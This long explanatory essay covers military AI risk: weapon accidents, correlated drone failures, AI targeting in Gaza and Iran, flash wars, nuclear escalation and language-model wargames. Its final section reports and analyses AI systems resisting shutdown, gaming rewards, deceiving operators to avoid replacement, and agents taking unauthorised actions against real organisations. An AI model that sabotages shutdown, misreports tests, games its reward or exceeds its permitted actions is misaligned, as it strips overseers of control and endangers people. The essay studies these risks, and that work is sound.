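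Misplaced trust in a computer does not seem to have contributed to the Lohatla accident. The gun's electric mode had computerised limits on where the barrels could point, so automation might have helped, unless the broken connection had also disabled those limits. Lohatla is therefore poor evidence about autonomous weapons choosing targets, though people have often cited it for that. It is better evidence of how little a person nearby can do once a fast weapon malfunctions.

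### How much damage before someone can stop it?

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that the danger of a faulty weapon depends on how much damage it can do before a person can intervene. If a human must approve each attack, the operator can stop using the weapon after one mistake. An autonomous weapon may repeat its mistake until someone notices and stops it or it runs out of ammunition.

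Suppose a faulty group of drones attacks a wrong target every five minutes. An operator who can stop it after ten minutes limits the damage to about two attacks. If jamming cuts the radio link for five hours, the group could make 60. Even if the jammed drones went wrong only a tenth as often, they would make six wrong attacks on average, three times as many as the group the operator could stop. Armies want autonomy largely because of jamming, so autonomous weapons may often operate where nobody can call them back. Scharre's argument assumes only a broken radio link, but a weapon that actively resisted being stopped would be even worse.

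For the same reason, autonomy is more dangerous in some weapons than in others. A drone with one small warhead can attack only once, but a warship with a hundred missiles, or a swarm that shares its targets, could do much more damage before anyone understood what was happening.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads quickly to the next and people have little time to step in. A system of 10 parts has 45 pairs that might interact, and a system of 100 parts has 4,950, so nobody can test every combination. Safety devices can make this worse because they add parts.

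The *Vincennes* fits this description well. The airliner left 27 minutes late, and unusual atmospheric conditions probably let the ship pick up a signal from a distant airfield. The sailor's equipment didn't follow the aircraft automatically, and the captain was in the middle of another fight. None of these problems alone would normally destroy an airliner. But people can find such a chain behind almost any accident once it has happened, so Perrow's theory explains accidents better than it predicts how often they will occur.

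Other researchers think good organisations can keep even dangerous systems very safe. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. They credited constant practice, overlapping checks and a willingness to let junior sailors halt operations. American submarines are perhaps the best evidence for this view. The US Navy lost 16 of them outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. It has since lost only one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which hadn't completed the programme.

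The Patriot and Lohatla accidents partly support the more optimistic view, because there were warnings before both. Exercises had exposed the failures in identifying friendly aircraft, and the gun's manufacturer knew about an earlier broken pin. An organisation that reported and fixed such problems might have prevented the deaths. But while a submarine crew can rehearse in conditions much like those of a normal voyage, armies have fewer chances to rehearse for a real war, and an enemy will try to create conditions that nobody has practised.

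*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a different explanation, focused on how armies buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, their comments come too late to change the basic design. The article's example is a Patriot battery that failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile in February 1991. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and a rounding error had put its clock off by about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the system looked for the missile in the wrong place. Israeli users had noticed the problem two weeks earlier, and the corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Better procedures at the base could have helped, but so could designers who knew that crews would leave the system running for days.

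### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can make people miss a problem that the machine missed or follow its bad advice despite evidence against it. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer that was usually but not always right. When the computer failed to point out an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without a computer.

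Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested a more military task in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. A basic training course could therefore lead soldiers to trust AI too much. However, most participants weren't soldiers, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

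Telling crews to trust machines less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have prevented every accident. The crew that shot down the airliner might have held fire if they had trusted Aegis more. Operators need to know when their equipment is likely to be wrong and have time to check it. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, but a crew that checked every target during a heavy missile attack might let a missile through.

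Human approval may mean even less when a computer produces targets faster than people can examine them. MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of research, summarises a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that overloaded operators may simply keep pressing "accept".

### One fault in ten thousand drones

A larger fleet averages out the failures of individual machines only if they fail independently. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on any day. If the failures are independent, about one drone fails each day. Five or more fail on the same day about once every nine months, ten or more about once in 25,000 years, and all 10,000 practically never.

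Now suppose the drones run the same software, and each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a hidden fault makes all 10,000 fail together. This common-mode failure happens on average once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The average is still one failed drone per day, but the army goes decades without an accident and then has 10,000 at once.

A good safety record is also much less reassuring if the drones share a fault. After five years, the army would have more than 18 million drone-days without a failure. If failures were independent, this would be strong evidence that the daily risk per drone was below about one in six million. But a shared fault would have had only about 1,800 days to appear. Even if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing each day, there is an 83% chance that five years will pass without it.

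The army could divide its drones into ten groups with different software. If each group had its own 1 in 10,000 daily chance of failing, one group would fail about every three years, but each failure would involve only 1,000 drones. Different software doesn't guarantee different faults, though. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same missile-defence program. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same tests far more often than chance would explain.

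Real fleets would usually fall between these extremes. The 48 South African guns shared a weak part, but only ten had sheared pins and only one killed anyone. The Patriot clock error grew with running time, so restarting a battery removed it for a while. Software updates are a greater worry because an army may install the same mistake everywhere overnight. An enemy could also find a shared fault and wait until battle to trigger it, which would make the 27-year average irrelevant. Armies can reduce these risks by updating a few drones at a time, limiting how many operate together and keeping some equipment that doesn't depend on the shared software.

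### AI-supported targeting in Gaza and Iran

The accidents so far involved equipment that tracked aircraft or aimed a gun. Much less is publicly known about errors in decision-support systems that propose targets.

The Israeli army has acknowledged using AI to help produce targets in Gaza, and says people make the decisions. The more serious claims come mainly from unnamed sources. In April 2024, six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that the army relied heavily on the list after a sample check found it about 90% accurate, and that some officers spent only around 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently.

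If the 90% figure held for the whole list, 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. Both results are calculated from disputed claims, and neither is a count of wrongful deaths. The public doesn't know how many people on the list the army attacked, how many of those were wrongly listed, or how often an analyst overruled the software. There is also little outside research. MINT Lab describes Kozlovski and Atay's *When Algorithms Decide Who Is a Target* (2024) as one of the few works in its collection to document a real use of military AI in an ongoing war.

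In *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*, Wilkins cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US military used intelligence gathered by Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to attack more than 3,000 targets in its 2026 strikes on Iran. By 6 March, the strikes had killed at least 1,332 Iranian civilians, including more than 175 pupils and staff at a girls' school. When Wilkins wrote that month, it was not known whether AI had been involved in the decision to attack the school.

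Dividing those civilian deaths by the number of targets would not give an error rate for the AI. Some civilians may have died in strikes that hit what commanders intended, and some mistakes may have come from old maps or human analysts. To tell whether the AI was at fault, investigators would need records of what data it received, what it recommended and what the people who approved the strike saw. Fogarty's team had such records from the *Vincennes*, and the records contradicted what several sailors remembered.

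### Why nobody knows the accident rate

An accident rate requires counts of both the accidents and the occasions when one could have happened, and armies rarely publish either. The Defense Science Board's full Patriot report is classified, and Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* records an opposition demand for the South African report, which was complete but still unpublished.

Even with good numbers, the accident rate depends on what one counts. The two Patriot shootdowns were one for every 20,500 allied flights, but they were also two of the 11 targets that the Defense Science Board describes Patriot engaging, or 18%. The board thought batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per observation tiny. An air force pilot might care most about the rate per flight, while an operator about to fire should care about the 18%.

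The known accidents are also an unusual sample. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, examines Flight 655 and the Patriot cases alongside Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, shot down over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, shot down over Iran in 2020. All 764 people on the three airliners died, and foreign governments and the victims' families demanded explanations. If a drone kills a farmer whom its operators recorded as a fighter, the death may never be investigated or listed as an accident. Armies may also hide failures that harmed nobody but would reveal a weakness to the enemy. Counts of known accidents are therefore probably too low, by an amount nobody can estimate well.

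### Do machines make fewer mistakes than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers in battle. A robot doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can hold its fire because its own survival matters less. This is a serious argument, since soldiers make terrible mistakes even without automation. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots saw two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

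There is good evidence that machines do some military tasks better than people. No human gunner could aim by hand at a ballistic missile, but the Defense Science Board counted eight of Patriot's nine attempts to stop one in Iraq as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But stopping a missile takes much less judgement than deciding whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or someone trying to surrender. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that systems trained on data can behave unpredictably in situations their training didn't cover. She gives no experimental evidence of how often this happens, but the target recognition on some Russian drones still makes many errors, which suggests that the problem is real.

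Soldiers can also improve. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that the international force in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties after 2009 by changing how it planned operations, with no apparent harm to its missions. One change was to study normal civilian activity in an area before attacking. An army evaluating a new machine should therefore compare it with well-trained soldiers who follow good procedures, and with soldiers who use the machine as an adviser.

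Arkin's claim is plausible for narrow tasks in places with few civilians, but unproven for most other fighting. A fair test would give soldiers and machines the same targets in the same conditions, including an enemy trying to fool them. It would also measure how many people die when each goes wrong, since every machine running the same software can repeat an error, while a pilot who misidentifies a helicopter doesn't pass the mistake on to other pilots. No army seems to have published such a test.

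## Could automated forces start or widen a war that nobody chose?

When opposing forces both use automated weapons, the weapons can react to each other. Paul Scharre and others worry that this could cause a flash war, in which automated reactions start or widen the fighting faster than people can intervene. No war has begun this way, so the evidence comes from an analogy with financial markets, some Cold War false alarms and a growing number of wargames.

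### How a flash war would unfold

In one hypothetical case, two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with armed robot boats. Both let their boats return fire without permission, because a boat that waits for permission may sink first. One night a fishing vessel bumps into one of the robot boats, whose software mistakes the collision for an attack and fires at the nearest enemy boat. The enemy boats fire back. Automated missile batteries on shore detect the shooting and attack the boats that seem to have started it, and the other side's weapons then attack the batteries. By the time an admiral understands what is happening, both navies have lost boats and one has lost people on land, although only the first boat malfunctioned. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call risks of this general kind systemic, because they can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

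If each automated reaction takes two seconds and an officer needs five minutes to understand the situation, there is time for 150 reactions before anyone steps in. Their total effect depends on how strongly each side responds. If every shot draws an average of 0.9 shots in return, the first shot leads to only about nine more and the exchange dies out. If every shot draws an average of 1.1, the exchange tends to grow until one side runs out of ammunition or targets. A flash war therefore requires both fast reactions and weapons that return more fire than they receive.

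Neither navy can check in advance whether an exchange of fire would run away, because that depends on both sides' rules and each side keeps its rules secret. A cautious navy that returns 0.8 shots for every one it receives could still get into a runaway exchange with a navy that returns 1.5, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, which is more than 1.

A burst of shooting between robots need not become a war, because the boats soon run out of missiles and someone has to decide whether to send more. Governments have often stopped fighting after deadly border incidents, and they could do the same here if they knew that a software error was to blame. But at first they would know only that the enemy had attacked them, and an enemy that had attacked on purpose might also blame its software.

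### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

The usual analogy is with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. According to the official inquiry by two US regulators, an investment firm had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when other people traded more, and took no account of the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which increased the volume of trading and so made the first program sell faster still. In one period of 14 seconds, the high-speed programs traded more than 27,000 contracts, but they ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. (Researchers still disagree about the causes. A British trader later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market with fake orders,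 including on that day.)

The exchange's computers then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied when it resumed. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

The analogy with trading programs fails here because rival armies have no shared authority that can halt both sides' weapons, and deaths can't be undone. An army could build a pause into its own weapons, but the enemy might destroy them if it didn't pause too. Trading programs also interact every day, so their owners can learn from small mishaps, while two armies' weapons might first interact in a crisis.

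In another respect the analogy exaggerates the danger. A trading program can sell billions of dollars' worth of contracts without moving anything, but boats and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets, which gives people some time to think. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace, or between forces that are already very close to each other.

### How AI could raise the risk of nuclear war

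Maas and colleagues think military AI is more likely to contribute to a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons than through killer robots. They distinguish deliberate escalation, where a state attacks because it expects to gain, from several unintended kinds. Escalation is inadvertent if leaders act on incorrect information, and accidental if human and machine failures combine to cause a launch without a proper decision. It is catalytic if a third party provokes two nuclear states into fighting, for example by hacking one of them.

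The most direct danger would be a machine that could launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. By most accounts, it could start a nuclear launch if its sensors detected an attack and it lost contact with the leadership, though a few people remained involved. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. Maas and colleagues found few states interested in automating launch decisions today, and most nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of those decisions.

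AI could also cause trouble much earlier, by producing a false warning. Engineers would have to use simulated data to train a system that detects nuclear attacks, because there are hardly any real attacks to learn from. Real attacks are also far rarer than the missiles that Patriot crews faced in Iraq, so even a good system's alarms would mostly be false. Suppose a system gives one false alarm every ten years, and a real surprise attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years, there would be 100 false alarms and one real one. If the system gave a tenth as many false alarms, 10 out of 11 alarms would still be false.

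The better system could be more dangerous than the old one if people trust it too much. If officers dismiss 99% of the old system's false alarms but only 80% of the new system's, they act on one false alarm in a thousand years with the old system and two with the new. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links this excessive trust, called automation bias, to periods of hype, often early in a technology's life.

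AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. If machines speed up ordinary warfare, a government may fear that it will lose before it can decide carefully about using its nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders launch them without further orders. Maas and colleagues add that a government could react the same way if it merely believed a rival had such AI.

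Another worry is that AI could reveal where a state's second-strike forces are, the weapons it expects to have left after a nuclear attack. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers on land, and software could combine the drones' reports with other intelligence almost immediately. Sensors in narrow seas, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines. Even if drones were sent only to watch, the other state could think they were scouting for a first strike.

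A state might also misjudge its rival's intentions. Some command networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a cyberattack meant to disrupt an army's communications could look like an attempt to disable the country's nuclear weapons. AI-generated disinformation could make it harder to establish the truth in time and would give third parties more ways to provoke a war.

These dangers make each other worse. A state that fears losing its missiles may prepare to launch them faster, which would leave it less time to find out that a warning is false.

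The main reply is that governments have strong reasons to avoid an unintended war or escalation. Armies want systems that work, and leaders want to control escalation themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that enough of their weapons would survive an attack. This seems right, but it means that the danger is greatest where states have small or vulnerable arsenals. One state can also make another more dangerous. If the United States became very good at finding a rival's launchers, the rival might automate its response even if the Americans automated nothing.

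### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches. Petrov later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with only five missiles, that he didn't trust the new system and that ground radar had detected no missiles.

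Nobody knows how likely nuclear war would have been if Petrov had trusted the machine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* says war could easily have resulted, which is a milder claim than the common one that he saved the world. But Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the country's leaders would have had to order a response although their radars showed no missiles. They might have done so, since it was a very tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

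The case proves that a warning system can report a nuclear attack when there is none and that a person can catch the mistake, but not that people usually will. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had time to check their equipment, yet they shot down an airliner even though their computers showed it climbing.

Petrov had several advantages that a future officer might lack. He distrusted the machine, its report was implausible, and he could compare it with a separate source. An officer who has worked with an excellent AI system for twenty years may trust it completely. A hacker could make a false attack look much more convincing than the five missiles Petrov's system reported. And if one program combined the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them, the officer would have no independent source to check.

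### A wargame with thinking machines

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that tested how automated forces might affect a crisis. Human experts played out a future confrontation in East Asia in which armies used AI and autonomous systems widely. In the game, the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation.

The players also gave their weapons more autonomy to show that they were determined to fight. This is an old idea in nuclear strategy. A driver in a game of chicken can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, because the other driver then has to swerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises recent experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which suggest that automation may similarly make nuclear threats more credible because it leaves people with less control. But the threat works only if the danger is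 real, and both drivers may throw away their wheels at the same moment.

RAND's game showed that experts find this kind of escalation plausible, but not how likely it is. It was an exploratory exercise rather than a controlled experiment, and people had to imagine how the weapons would behave. A comparison game with the same crisis but no autonomous weapons would have provided better evidence, because wargames with ordinary weapons can also escalate.

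### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers have since had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the leaders. In each simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), a single model ran eight fictional nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. Each turn, a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three situations, one of which began without any conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

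All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly, and tended to build up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the peaceful starting situation, GPT-3.5 ordered about one per simulation, out of hundreds of actions, and GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 ordered none. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm ordered by far the most, at about 7% of all its actions. It once justified an attack by remarking that many countries have nuclear weapons and adding, "We have it! Let's use it."

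These results are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all five models. The scoring also made escalation easy to find. A hostile but non-violent action added 12 points to a nation's escalation score, while a peaceful action subtracted only two. Rivera and colleagues chose these weights because they considered hostile actions much more harmful, and they tried other weights as a check. They called their study a proof of concept rather than a full assessment of the risk.

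Rivera and colleagues' game had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with teams of national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions but differed systematically on the rest, and some models chose more aggressive responses than the experts. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers first asked them to simulate a discussion between the players or simply asked what a team would do. In the simulated discussions, the players hardly interacted, and changing their backgrounds didn't change the decisions realistically, which makes language models doubtful substitutes for a group of people who disagree.

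### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players publicly announced what they would do, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

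At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a nuclear attack on the other's homeland or went further. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after an action at the nuclear level.

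Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne concludes that a model that seems safe in one setting may be dangerous in another. He can't be certain that the deadlines caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the game's rules then escalated. Payne's rules gave every action at the nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally coming out one to three steps higher than the player intended. The opponent saw the result but not that it was an accident. If the chance is 10% each time, a player who takes ten such actions has about a 65% chance of at least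 one accident. Leaders who stay just short of disaster for long enough are therefore likely to cause one unintentionally.

The game rewarded escalation, which partly explains why the models escalated so much. The side that acted more forcefully generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won immediately. The scoring counted territory and damage to armed forces, but not civilian deaths. Payne also told the models to play particular characters, one of them an unpredictable leader with a high tolerance for risk. He replies that each model kept its own style whichever leader it played, so the roles can't fully explain their behavior. But he acknowledges that 21 games are too few to measure most of these differences precisely.

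### Does play in a game predict what an army would do?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test and found much lower rates of nuclear choices. The researchers gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the wording and the country that the model was advising. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Each model chose a nuclear option between 8% and 23% of the time, nearly always to threaten rather than use the weapons. Choosing at random would have produced a nuclear option 40% of the time.

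These figures are more consistent with Payne's than they seem, because he counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Gemini had the highest rate of actual nuclear use in their test, at 1.9%. If two players each made 16 independent choices at that rate, about as many as in Payne's average game, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of them used a nuclear weapon.

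It is harder to tell from either study how a model really tends to behave. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and for three of them the rate rose when the question mentioned a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues also describe a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. If the language can change a model's advice, an army can't safely assume that the model will behave as it did in a study.

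No army seems to plan to let a language model run a nuclear crisis. Armies are more likely to use one to gather intelligence, as American forces reportedly did against Iran, or to draft options for commanders, as SPECTR does in tests by several Ukrainian units. People would then decide, but a model can influence their decision by what it leaves out. If a model advising the military were as unwilling to make concessions as Payne's players were, a president might receive five well-argued plans but not the one that would end the crisis.

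The studies are therefore more useful as warnings about what to test than as forecasts. An army could test whether its own system makes escalation more likely by giving the same simulated crisis to officers who use it and officers who don't, and repeating this with different deadlines and wording, which none of these experiments did.

### Why losing a drone may calm a crisis

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that using drones can also limit escalation in a crisis. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), groups of national-security professionals played the same crisis, but some lost a drone and others lost an aircraft with people on board. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, which he calls remote-controlled restraint. With nobody dead, players felt less anger and less need to retaliate.

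In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone worth more than $100 million. President Trump approved air strikes and then called them off. He said the strikes might have killed 150 people, which would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have had other reasons, but it is hard to imagine him giving this one if Iran had killed an American crew.

Drones may still cause more incidents, since governments use them more freely and enemies shoot at them more readily. If drones made incidents three times as common but each one only a quarter as likely to lead to war, the total risk of war would fall by a quarter. If each were half as likely, the total risk would rise by half. Lin-Greenberg's games are good evidence about what happens after an incident, but they don't show how many incidents there will be.

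His players also had time to think, which people in a flash war would not. But engineers could program some of the same restraint into the machines. A warship with 300 sailors has to defend itself, but a robot boat could hold its fire after being hit and wait for orders, because nobody would die if it sank. In the strait with two rival navies, rules like this could keep the average response below one shot for each shot received. Each navy would have to accept losing some boats to a surprise attack, so its decision to adopt such rules would probably depend on what the boats cost and how many it had.

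### Can better information prevent a war?

States can end up in wars they didn't intend because they misjudge each other's strength or intentions, so AI that gives leaders a more accurate picture could prevent some wars. Software could search thousands of satellite images and find that a rival's troops are still in their barracks. Software could also help expose a false alarm. On 9 November 1979, American computers falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack, found nothing and ended the alert within minutes.

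But good information doesn't guarantee good predictions. The models in Payne's games usually predicted their opponents' next moves fairly accurately, but they made some of their worst mistakes just before a deadline, when a wrong prediction lost them the game. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's record of empty threats might hide a real attack, yet still predicted only another threat. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973, when it saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering but largely dismissed the danger until the day they attacked.

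Accurate information can also make an attack more tempting. Satellite images showing that a rival's missile launchers are still in their usual places may reassure a government that no attack is coming, but they also show it where to aim.

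## Could a military AI system escape its operators' control?

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) uses "loss of control" for AI systems that act with substantial autonomy and pursue objectives their operators can't reliably predict, constrain or override. In a flash war, by contrast, every weapon might do exactly what its designers intended, and officers could stop the fighting if they had more time. Most people use "loss of control" more loosely, to include weapons that malfunction, weapons hijacked by an enemy, software that pursues a stated goal in a way nobody wanted, and AI that works against the people who run it. These events have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a stronger gear connection might have prevented the deaths at Lohatla, but it wouldn't stop an enemy from hacking a weapon.

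### Malfunctions, hijackings, unwanted methods and hostile AI

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a petrol station, where its software chose the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. It missed and exploded nearby, according to Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* adds that the drone apparently had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back. But the Russians had built it that way, and artillery shells can't be called back either. The miss looks like an ordinary malfunction, and people chose to let a machine pick a target near civilians.

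The operators of a military AI system could lose control of it to a hijacker. In 2012 researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false satellite-navigation signals to make a small helicopter drone dive towards the ground. Iran claimed to have captured an American RQ-170 drone in a similar way in 2011, but American officials blamed a malfunction. False signals only mislead a drone about its position. A hijacker who wanted to choose its targets would have to steal the codes that protect its commands or corrupt its software. If a weapon keeps learning after it enters service, an enemy could also use camouflage and deception to distort what it learns, Homeland Security Newswire warns.

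Software can also reach its goal by unwanted methods. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. But the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, yet scored about 20% more than human players on average. The software was working correctly, but the designers had rewarded something slightly different from what they wanted.

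An AI that works against its operators would be harder to notice. For example, a system that plans an army's supply deliveries might pick up a second goal during training, that of staying in operation. When the army prepares to replace it, the system might report that the replacement has failed its tests and divert spare parts to the data centre that runs its own software. Everything would seem to its operators to be working. Such an AI is hostile only in the sense that its goals conflict with theirs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a system can be dangerous without consciousness or hatred.

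There is no public evidence that a military AI has escaped its operators' control, but researchers have seen simpler forms of resistance in the laboratory. In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. The model often disabled the script, though much less often when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It may have done so only to finish the problems. If so, an ordinary task can be enough to make a model resist its operators, even if it has no secret goal.

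### The drone that was said to have attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a London conference about a simulation in which a drone attacked its operator. Robinson and Bridgewater reported the talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the main passage on his blog. Hamilton said the drone had to find and destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, but a person made the final decision on each attack. Its training had rewarded destroying sites, so it attacked the operator when the operator's refusals prevented this. After the trainers penalised it for attacking the operator, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders.

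After the story spread around the world, Hamilton said he had misspoken. In his correction, reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer*, he described a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment, nor would we need to," he said, because the outcome was plausible anyway. The story therefore isn't evidence of how any drone has behaved, but the reasoning behind it may still be sound.

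Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each site it destroys. It finds ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. The drone scores 70 if it obeys, and 100 if it kills the operator first and then destroys all ten. A 500-point penalty for killing the operator would reduce the second score to −400, but the drone could still score 100 by destroying the communications tower instead. If the designers penalised that too, the drone might score 100 by flying behind a hill where no signal can reach it.

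It would be better to award points only for attacks the operator has approved. A drone that destroyed the tower would then receive no approvals and score nothing. However, the drone would be useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio. If the designers let it attack without approval whenever it lost contact, it would again score 30 extra points by losing contact. They could avoid this by having the operator approve seven sites before launch and letting the drone attack only those, which would earn it 70 points with or without a radio link. But the drone then couldn't attack a site that nobody had known about before launch.

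Hamilton's drone would also need to have learned, probably by trial and error in a simulator, that its operator and the tower existed and that attacking them raised its score. Software that only recognises tanks can't learn this, but models trained on human writing already contain a great deal of information about operators, orders and radio towers. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes a test in California in which the company Scout AI used such models to direct an attack. A large model planned the mission and gave instructions to smaller ones on a ground vehicle and several drones, and one drone blew up an unarmed truck without further human intervention. The company expected to need at least another year of development. Michael Horowitz, who used to work on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, told reporters that it is difficult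 to verify that such models behave reliably.

### What AI agents did outside their instructions in 2026

Better evidence of unwanted methods comes from software agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in a statement of 21 July, listed by Kempkey and colleagues, that the two companies were working together to deal with the incident.

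On 28 July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a similar problem in its own tests. The *Incident Report* says AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for its approval, but the project's human maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

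Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the tenth, or 3% of its 35 runs. The remaining five models did nothing similar in 44 runs. These rates aren't reliable estimates of how often each model would misbehave elsewhere, partly because one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

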